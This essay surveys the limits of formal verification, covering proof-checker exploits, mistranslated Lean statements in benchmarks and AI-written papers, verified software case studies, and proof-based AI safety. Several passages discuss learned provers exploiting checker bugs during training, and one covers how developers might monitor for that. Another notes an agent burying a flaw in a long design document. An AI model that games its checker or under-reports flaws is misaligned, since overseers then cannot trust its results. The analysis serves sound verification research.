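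Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the `apply?` bug as an example of a problem Comparator doesn't address. Their example looks mistaken. Lean never added the theorem to the environment, so the theorem would be missing from the export and step 4 would fail.

The tool's guarantee holds only if people write the challenge somewhere the submission can't alter it. They also must not compile the submission outside the sandbox first, because its code could change the challenge. Someone also has to make sure that the challenge states the intended theorem.

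Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and these need an extra check. Suppose a challenge tests whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requesting a proposition A and a proof that A is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so according to its documentation, a person or another program must always inspect such definitions.

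### Stricter checks during training

A judge that checks the finished proof protects whoever receives it, but by then training may already have reinforced an exploit. GasStationManager complains in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that current training encourages models to break the checker and that nobody is notified when they do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest possible verification for the reward itself.

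Chris Bailey, the author of nanoda, objected that replaying a whole environment takes too long for a training loop. As a compromise, Rute suggested a fast check during training and a rigorous one at intervals and for all published results. This seems reasonable because a weak training check gives the developers a worse prover, like DeepSeek's small model, whereas a weak final check may lead other people to believe a false theorem. The periodic checks need to be frequent enough that developers can discard a model before it starts using an exploit regularly.

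GasStationManager also proposed mixing false statements into the training problems. An accepted proof of a false statement would reveal a fault in the checker. However, if developers discard every model that gets caught this way, they may select models that exploit the checker only on other problems. Rute added that a language model may not attempt a statement that is obviously false.

A second language model can also read the proofs. GasStationManager gave the bad miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both identified the `apply?` line as a gap, but they also rejected a valid proof that relied on a long calculation. Newer models would probably do better, but this kind of review is more useful for choosing which proofs people should inspect than for deciding which to accept.

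Developers can also keep one checker out of training and use it only on finished proofs. Training can't select for exploits of a checker that never affects the reward, although an exploit of another checker may still work on it.

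## Does the formal statement say what people take it to say?

A judge such as Comparator can confirm that a submission proves the theorem in the challenge file, but someone has to write that file. In the Xena post mentioned earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily even a short statement goes wrong. His example amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
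```

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean definition that lets a, b and c be any values in ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, looks like the same statement but is false, because ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition, because the proposition only has to be well-formed, not true.

A kernel checks the proof of the formal statement it is given, so even a better kernel wouldn't catch a mismatch between that statement and the theorem the author had in mind. Pollack raises this problem with the question "What theorem is it?" Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to humans to address.

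Someone would notice Buzzard's mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* gives three small examples that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. One proves 2 + 2 = 5 after redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. Another proves it in a number system whose only member is 0, so 4 and 5 both equal 0. The third proves that 1 is prime, using a definition of "prime" that omits the requirement that the number be at least 2. The lists of axioms contained nothing suspicious, and only reading the statements and definitions exposed the tricks.

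Honest authors make similar mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem compares two sets:

- M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so its members are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.
- N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. This equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N has the same members as M, plus 1.

In ordinary algebra, M is a proper subset of N, and the problem asks for a proof of this. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0. For b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, b² − 4b is therefore 0, and N's formula, b² − 4b + 5, gives 5. N loses both 1 and 2, which makes it a proper subset of M. The formal statement is false, and a prover could prove the reverse inclusion, which anyone reading the formulas as ordinary algebra would reject.

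### Lean code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still considers an impressive achievement. A reader of the post, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

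OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't mean that Lean had checked the theorem in a paper's title. Buzzard adds that for many of the papers nobody had yet compared the Lean statement with the paper's theorem, though he had no reason to expect further problems.

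In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. Lean accepted a proof that a counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many counterexamples. The accepted theorem doesn't cover that claim.

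### How much there is to read

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with its informal version quickly if the definitions are familiar. This is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from the AI-generated library Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families.

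A reader who reads only the statement and its definitions can therefore skip about 98% of the imported code, but the rest is still 14 times as long as HOL Light's kernel. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is even longer, at over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

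### An audit of five benchmarks

In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published a larger-scale search for faulty statements. It covered 13 versions of five benchmarks that researchers use to test learned provers, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their metaprograms search each statement for risky patterns, such as a division, and then try to prove a condition that would make the pattern harmless, such as that the denominator cannot be 0. They report a finding only if this proof attempt fails. Other checks look for numbers that make the statement false, or for hypotheses that contradict one another.

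The audit made 4,833 findings. These were the largest groups, along with the counterexamples:

| Finding | Number | Why it matters in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | a / 0 is 0 for ordinary fractions |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | 2 − 3 is 0 |
| Function outside its usual domain | 540 | The square root of a negative real number is 0 |
| Division of whole numbers | 538 | 7 / 2 is 3 |
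| Axiom in the problem file | 199 | A prover can cite the axiom instead of proving anything |
| Counterexample | 79 | The statement is false |

Most findings are warnings, not errors, since a theorem that divides by n may well be true when n is 0. In 398 cases the tools produced a machine-checkable certificate showing, for example, that a statement is unprovable or that its hypotheses can never hold. More than half of these were in one benchmark, DeepSeek's ProverBench, which also contained all 199 axioms. The totals don't give an error rate, because several versions of a benchmark share problems and the same fault can count more than once.

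Searching for patterns doesn't reveal whether a formal statement matches the original problem. The 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asked contestants to prove an inequality and determine when equality holds, but some formal versions include only the inequality. A formal version of a problem about 997 points in the plane omits the requirement that the points be distinct, and the claim is false if they all coincide.

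Another faulty statement could have misled a prover's developers. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. No word can meet the hypotheses, so a prover can derive any conclusion about such words without solving the intended problem. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

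Omitting part of a theorem's conclusion makes it weaker, while omitting a hypothesis makes it stronger and possibly false. Sometimes an omitted hypothesis is harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the formal statement of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a space V has finite dimension, which they call essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean assumes, so a proof of the formal statement would also prove the textbook's version.

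These errors can raise or lower benchmark scores. Twenty problems originally had unprovable statements, so two provers solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek's small model solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. In ProofNet, where some statements had been too weak, repairs lowered the provers' scores.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and published a Lean proof and a 166-page paper. Whether the formal theorem is the right theorem is a separate question from whether the formal proof follows the paper's argument. People can easily mistake an objection to the paper's argument for an objection to the theorem.

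Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the formal proof does not follow the paper. One of their examples is an estimate for a function φ that solves an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean proof needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so its estimate is weaker. The difference arises as follows:

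1. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k.
2. To solve for φ, divide the size of each wave by a number that can be small. This can make the wave larger by a factor of roughly |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ more.
4. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. After the increases in steps 2 and 3, the terms still shrink like 1/|k|³. With m + 5 derivatives, they shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

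In two dimensions, such a sum converges if its terms shrink faster than 1/|k|² by some fixed power of |k|. Both versions meet this condition, so the paper's estimate looks right, and the Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs. The extra derivative is harmless because F has derivatives of every order.

In their other main example, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure by citing a known theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead combines an easier version of the theorem with another inequality and reaches a different bound, which includes a quantity absent from the paper's. This route may have been easier for an AI system to formalize from scratch.

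Bastounis and colleagues explain why such mismatches should be common. If developers count any accepted proof of the right statement as success, an AI system can succeed without following the written argument. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The Lean proof established the theorem but did not support the written proof.

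They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct. A reader has to compare the formal statement with the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem description to decide whether it is the right theorem. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, identifies its two main results as alternatives C and D in that description, which concern breakdown in ordinary infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically. The repository describes the code as formalizing the "results" in the papers, so the proofs in the code may differ from those in the papers.

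The physicist and blogger Francisco Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, replied that people should validate the Lean code, not the paper. He had read the paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places. He thinks an AI wrote it after reading the Lean proof, which would make discrepancies unsurprising. He also thinks that one conceptual error anywhere in the 423,500 lines of Lean would destroy the proof, but this is true only of errors in the definitions on which the statement depends. An intermediate lemma may not mean what its name suggests, but the kernel has checked that the lemmas, as written, lead to the final theorem.

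The mismatch still matters to anyone who uses the paper. A mathematician who cites the estimate with m + 4 derivatives relies on a claim that the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish. Mathematicians also read proofs to find ideas they can use elsewhere, and a wrong explanation of a true theorem would mislead them. Bastounis and colleagues are right that such papers need ordinary peer review.

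Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general argument, which is less persuasive. A textbook might define n as the least number for which some equation has no solution, set r = 1/(n + 1), and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every number, then n and r don't exist. Lean may accept a translation anyway, because Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1. Bastounis and colleagues show that even a program that could solve the halting problem couldn't decide for every such equation whether n exists. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

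This rules out a translator that handles every conceivable text correctly, but it has little bearing on ordinary papers. A careful author who defines n this way also proves that n exists, and the translator can translate that proof. If the text has no such proof, the translator can report a gap, as a human referee would.

### Testing a definition

Readers still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but trusted libraries can make the reading much shorter. Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. If one of its widely used definitions were wrong, somebody would probably have investigated after failing to prove an expected theorem. Readers still need to know Mathlib's conventions. Most of the risky patterns in the benchmarks came from standard operations, such as subtraction and division, whose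 behavior in Lean is well documented.

Authors can test new definitions by proving facts that ought to follow from them. Anyone who tried to prove that 1 is not prime would have noticed the faulty definition of "prime". Authors can also construct an example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses, which would have been impossible for the problem about repeating words. To test a formal definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, one could prove that the defined group is simple and has 7,920 elements. Such a test doesn't always identify the group, though, because there are two different simple groups with 20,160 elements.

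A stronger test is to have two people write a definition independently and then prove the two versions equivalent. For example, the first release of ProofNet described a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, meaning points that other members of the set approach arbitrarily closely. A later version used Mathlib's definition, `Perfect`. Mathematicians treat these descriptions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are. Once that proof exists, a reader can check whichever definition is easier to understand. If only one author made a mistake, the proof should fail. It may succeed if both misunderstood the concept in the same way, which could easily happen if one language model wrote both versions.

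Language models can also compare formal statements with the originals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better, but at that accuracy they can only help people choose which statements to read, as with reviews of proofs.

Meta's experience in spring 2026 shows the risk of relying on such reviews. The company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. AI systems had done most of the checking that the Lean statements matched the textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed the result. Jack McCarthy examined one book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found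 that the project's algebraic geometry folder had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib.

### A deep proof as evidence

The Xena post says that the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct. A difficult theorem is a demanding test of the definitions it uses. Suppose the formal definition of one sporadic group described some other group. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and a sound checker would not accept a proof of it.

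This evidence is much better at exposing definitions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered all finite simple groups, the theorem would be true and almost trivial to prove. An extra entry for a group that isn't simple wouldn't prevent a proof either. Someone could guard against both errors by reading the definitions with them in mind, or by proving that each sporadic entry describes exactly one group and that this group is simple.

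An unproved conjecture offers no such evidence, so checking the 10,000 lines behind the Hodge statement depends on reading them and on smaller tests. If a prover later settles the conjecture, the difficulty of the proof will be evidence about whether the formal statement is right. The AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 124 from those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people noticed only afterwards that the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. When an AI system tries hundreds of open problems, the first ones it solves are likely to be those that a mistake in the formal statement has made easier. A surprisingly short solution is therefore a good reason to reread the statement before announcing the result.

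## What does a proof about a program say about the program that runs?

When a theorem is about software, the formal statement has to match both the author's intention and the machine that runs the software. Suppose someone proves in Lean that a function `sort` puts every list in order. In the logic, `sort` is a mathematical function that uses no memory, takes no time and cannot crash. But the computer runs machine code that a compiler made from `sort`, on a physical chip. A fault in the compiler or the chip can make the computer get the order wrong even though the theorem is true of the function.

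For a Lean program, several things come between the two:

1. Lean's compiler turns the function into C code, and a C compiler turns that into machine code. Rocq users often start with extraction, which translates a verified function into OCaml.
2. The machine code calls Lean's runtime, which manages memory. It may also call foreign code, meaning functions written in another language.
3. The operating system loads the program, gives it memory, and reads and writes its files.
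4. The processor, memory and devices carry out the instructions.

The compiler faults that make native evaluation risky inside proofs can therefore also break a verified program, without making any theorem false.

Programs in other languages must also be translated from source code into an object in the logic. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, use Aeneas and similar tools to translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems prove it correct. As with con-ron, the result depends on a faithful translation. The connection between proof and program is weaker still when engineers write a model of a design and then write the program separately. Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, has a formal specification, but *finding bugs in raft implementations*, by the testing company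 Antithesis, describes faults in programs that implement it.

### Refinement

Refinement is the usual way to connect two levels by proof. A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. For example, a specification may let a memory allocator return any free page. A program that always returns the free page with the lowest number refines this specification, but one that sometimes returns a page already in use does not.

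Refinements can be chained:

```
behaviors(machine code) ⊆ behaviors(C code) ⊆ behaviors(specification)
```

If both inclusions hold, the machine code does only what the specification allows. So if the specification forbids corrupting a file, the machine code never corrupts one. Different people can prove the two inclusions with different tools. A verified compiler comes with a single proof that the left inclusion holds for every program it compiles. Alternatively, a tool can compare the C code with the machine code after each compilation.

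Refinement preserves only the properties covered by its definition of "behavior". If behavior means only the program's output, a cryptographic program can refine its specification and still leak a secret key through its running time. A program that outputs nothing also refines any specification that only forbids certain outputs.

### Testing lean-zip

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a weekend experiment in which Claude tried to break lean-zip.

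The experimenter removed all theorems, specifications and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. He also removed the optional links to the original C version of zlib. Claude then used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on past attacks on zlib, and used several tools that detect memory misuse. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability.

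The memory vulnerability was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, a runtime function reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but 64-bit arithmetic drops the 2⁶⁴, so the function reserved only 23 bytes. Lean then read a file into this space as if the space were enormous, and could overwrite the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean up to then.

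The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The parser took the size of the compressed data from the ZIP file's header and called Lean's runtime to read that many bytes, without checking whether the file was that long. If the size in the header was several exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed. The missing check also let an attacker trigger the overflow in the runtime by setting the size in the header to the largest possible value.

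A proof that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have blocked both attacks, but a proof that it returns the right data might not have, because Lean's logic has no memory limit. Proofs that code doesn't crash are becoming practical at scale. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove the absence of crashes for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, under stated assumptions about execution and limits on the inputs.

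Claude, unaware of the proofs, found no memory faults in the C code that Lean had generated from lean-zip and called the library "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". This is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code with no theorems, and the testing tools mainly looked for crashes and memory misuse, not wrong output. The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

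### Earlier tests of verified software

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a much larger test of a verified program. The researchers wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard, so each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared checksums of the final values of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

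Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of the GCC compiler produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code. All six were in the part that first processes the C source, and that part had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One field in a PowerPC instruction holds 16 bits, but the model didn't include that limit, so the compiler could produce numbers too large to fit. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them.

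CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the source processing. By early 2011, Csmith had tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. Csmith found bugs in the optimizing stages of all the other compilers tested. In CompCert, the proof covers those stages.

Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, whereas the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways, and so have different bugs. Someone worried about the compiler can therefore learn a lot by building verified source code with two unrelated compilers and comparing the results.

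Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers cooperate. They read the code, simulated faulty networks and disks, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

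| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a single system call to deliver a client's whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported any program as verified if the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the server to carry out the same request twice |

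Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in this layer. The faulty code was mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, and was typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes it a good target for testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test it, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing entry in a log, and when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory set aside for them. As with lean-zip's parser, the program crashed even though it did nothing wrong according to the logic. The proof about the function was correct, but it didn't account for the size of that memory.

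The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that the server no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't require filtering. Whoever is right, deliberately breaking a program is a good way to find out what its specification leaves open.

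### What seL4 assumes

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, list the assumptions behind their proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs show that the C code refines an abstract specification. On some processor types, an automatic tool extends this result to the machine code, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler or linker. The developers acknowledge that two of the solvers the tool uses offer less assurance than a proof assistant does.

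seL4's developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the system, are correct. They also assume that the processor's caches are managed correctly. A device such as a disk controller can use direct memory access (DMA) to write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty device could overwrite the operating-system kernel this way, so the developers assume that such devices are absent or well behaved.

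A less obvious assumption concerns virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Virtual memory can also change how the operating-system kernel reaches its own memory. The developers assume that memory behaves ordinarily while the kernel runs, and they prove the conditions that they think justify this. Isabelle checks those proofs, but it can't check whether the developers have included every condition needed.

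seL4's developers advise worried readers to worry about these assumptions before worrying about the logic or the prover. The record of verified software supports them. None of the failures in lean-zip, CompCert or the three distributed systems came from a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

### Proving xv6 down to its bytes

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) removes several of these assumptions for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel (41 KB) running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. If the compiler introduces an error that matters to the theorem, the proof fails.

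| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Automatic tool checks their output on some processor types | Proof is about the compiled bytes |
| Assembly and startup code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Address translation | Partly assumed | Included in the model |
| DMA devices | Assumed absent or well behaved | Disk controller included in the model |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Leaks between programs | Ruled out, except through channels missing from the model, such as timing | Not covered |
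| Processor | Assumed to match its model | Assumed to match its model, with tests |

Under close direction, Claude agents wrote most of the proof's 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days. Any change to xv6's source code moves addresses in the compiled file and breaks proofs throughout. The two researchers updated the proof for new versions 26 times, and an agent typically needed about 35 minutes for each update.

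The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran the system to check that something does. Reading the whole statement would mean reading about 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 more that describe the processor.

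The processor description is the official model from RISC-V International, the organization behind the RISC-V standard, and the proof exposed a bug in it. A processor looks up each program's memory in a table and marks an entry when the program uses that memory. In the model, the processor marked an entry by writing the whole entry back without checking whether it was still valid. If another core had just erased the entry to reuse the memory, the write would restore it, and the program could again reach memory that no longer belonged to it. The researchers found the bug when they couldn't prove that the tables stayed correct, and the model's developers agreed that it was a real fault.

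This fault made the model's processor behave worse than it should, which hindered the proof. A fault that makes the model behave better than real hardware is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody notices. Early versions of the xv6 model had several such faults. They handled disk requests strictly in order, made every write to memory visible to all cores at once, and never let a core run outdated instructions from its cache.

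The researchers wrote 77 test cases and ran them on the emulator QEMU, and ran those that applied on a physical RISC-V board and a simulated open-source processor. They then tried to prove that the model could produce each result they observed, and found 35 discrepancies. QEMU could carry out disk requests in a different order, and it produced combinations of memory values that the model ruled out. On the physical board, a program that changed its own instructions kept running the old ones until it told the processor to refresh them. The researchers changed the model and repaired the proofs. Their memory model is still stricter than the RISC-V standard, so the theorem doesn't cover every processor that the standard permits.

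The proof exposed bugs that testing had missed. Developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, which starts up in a different mode from the one in the RISC-V specification. xv6 depended on QEMU's mode without setting it, and would have failed on hardware that followed the specification. The project found ten bugs in xv6's operating-system kernel, one in its `grep` program, and two in the processor model and the tool that translates it into Lean.

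An early version of the theorem about recovering files after a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. That left nothing to recover, so the theorem proved nothing useful. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the work was finished.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. Parts of it have proofs in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, published on February 5, 2026 by the cryptography auditor Symbolic Software, contrasts Cryspen's promise of "the highest level of assurance" with several vulnerabilities in its libraries. Symbolic Software refers to Cryspen as CE Labs.

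Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He said that the proofs cover only some modules and that Cryspen documents which ones. He described two of the recent bugs, both in unverified code, and added that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. This matched his experience with HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F*. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, but most of its bugs had been in the small amount of unverified C code around it.

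Symbolic Software took this as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* presented three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers:

- One step in ML-KEM turns a small number x back into a larger one by computing 3329x / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, one adds 2ᵈ⁻¹ before dividing and then drops the remainder. The specification added 1664 instead. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832.
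- The specification for encryption added polynomials in two incompatible representations, because it left out a conversion.
- A lemma claimed that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

The Rust code was correct in all three places. Nobody had noticed the errors because the build system admitted the modules involved, meaning F* accepted their claims without checking them. This was the default for modules that take a long time to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that overrode it. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass a fresh verification of all the code. Cryspen's status table listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, and Cryspen's package description, *ML-KEM*, also called the serialization code formally verified. But a comment at the top of the source file gave its status as "Lax".

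Both sides have a point. Bhargavan's statement about the code holds, since none of the three errors made the program compute a wrong result. "Bugs in verified code" is also an odd description of modules that, on Symbolic Software's own evidence, nobody had verified. But users could learn which parts had proofs only from Cryspen's documentation, which was wrong about at least one module. For anyone deciding whether to rely on the library, this matters more than the wording of Bhargavan's claim.

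The code and the specification gave different results, so an honest attempt to prove that they agreed would have failed and exposed the mistake. Running the proofs would have fixed most of this problem, and Symbolic Software went too far in arguing that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

Symbolic Software (2026) later reported that the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, relied on a wrong specification of certain Intel processor instructions. This kind of error is harder to guard against because the proofs used the specification as an axiom, and F* does not compare axioms with the processor. Checking the proofs more thoroughly would not reveal the error. Someone has to run the instructions and compare the results with the specification.

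Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its account, accused it of bad faith and then adopted its fixes. Bhargavan doesn't discuss this in the post, except to ask reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen. Cryspen has since repaired two other faults in ML-DSA, and VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) lists further repairs to unverified code.

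Symbolic Software's full account, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), reported 13 vulnerabilities by June, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ in how well they document their proofs and whether they routinely run them.

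### How far proof can reach

Proof can close any gap between two things that have exact descriptions, such as compiled bytes, a runtime library, an operating system or a circuit design. A model can also include memory limits, so that a proof can rule out crashes like Verdi's. The main obstacle used to be labor. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that one person directing AI agents took five weeks to connect application code, through a verified compiler, to the design of a RISC-V processor, which then went to a chip manufacturer.

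Some of these connections rely on automatic solvers, which can be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for solvers' answers, so that users no longer have to trust the solver. It identifies the specifications and the tools that protect them as the weaker link, since those tools are ordinary code. Cryspen's build settings are an example of this weakness.

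A finished chip has no exact description. It may have a manufacturing defect or run too hot, or a cosmic ray may flip a bit in its memory, and a proof about its design can't rule these out. If a model includes how long each instruction takes, a proof can show that a program doesn't leak its key under that model, but only measurements can show whether the chip keeps to the modeled times. Such tests can refute a model, but they can't confirm it for every case. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still know of a difference between QEMU and their processor model in how each stores recent address lookups.

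Engineers can also combine proof with measurement. They can prove that a system with error-correcting memory survives any single flipped bit, but they have to measure how often a second bit flips before the memory corrects the first, because that rate depends on the hardware and its surroundings.

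## What does a proof-based AI safety claim still ask us to trust?

A proof that an AI system will never harm anyone needs a model of everything the system can affect, including people, while a proof about a processor needs only a model of the processor. Some researchers want such safety proofs anyway, because if a sound checker accepts a proof, nobody has to trust its author.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that society should deploy powerful AI only as programs that carry machine-checked proofs of safety. An untrusted AI system may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. They consider the checker the easy part, since one for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. They would extend the rule to physical actions through "provable contracts", their name for secure hardware that checks a proof before it lets a device act. A DNA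 synthesizer would not run without a proof that the order was safe, and a data center's chips would not run uncertified code. Someone who used AI to design a deadly virus would face such a check at every stage.

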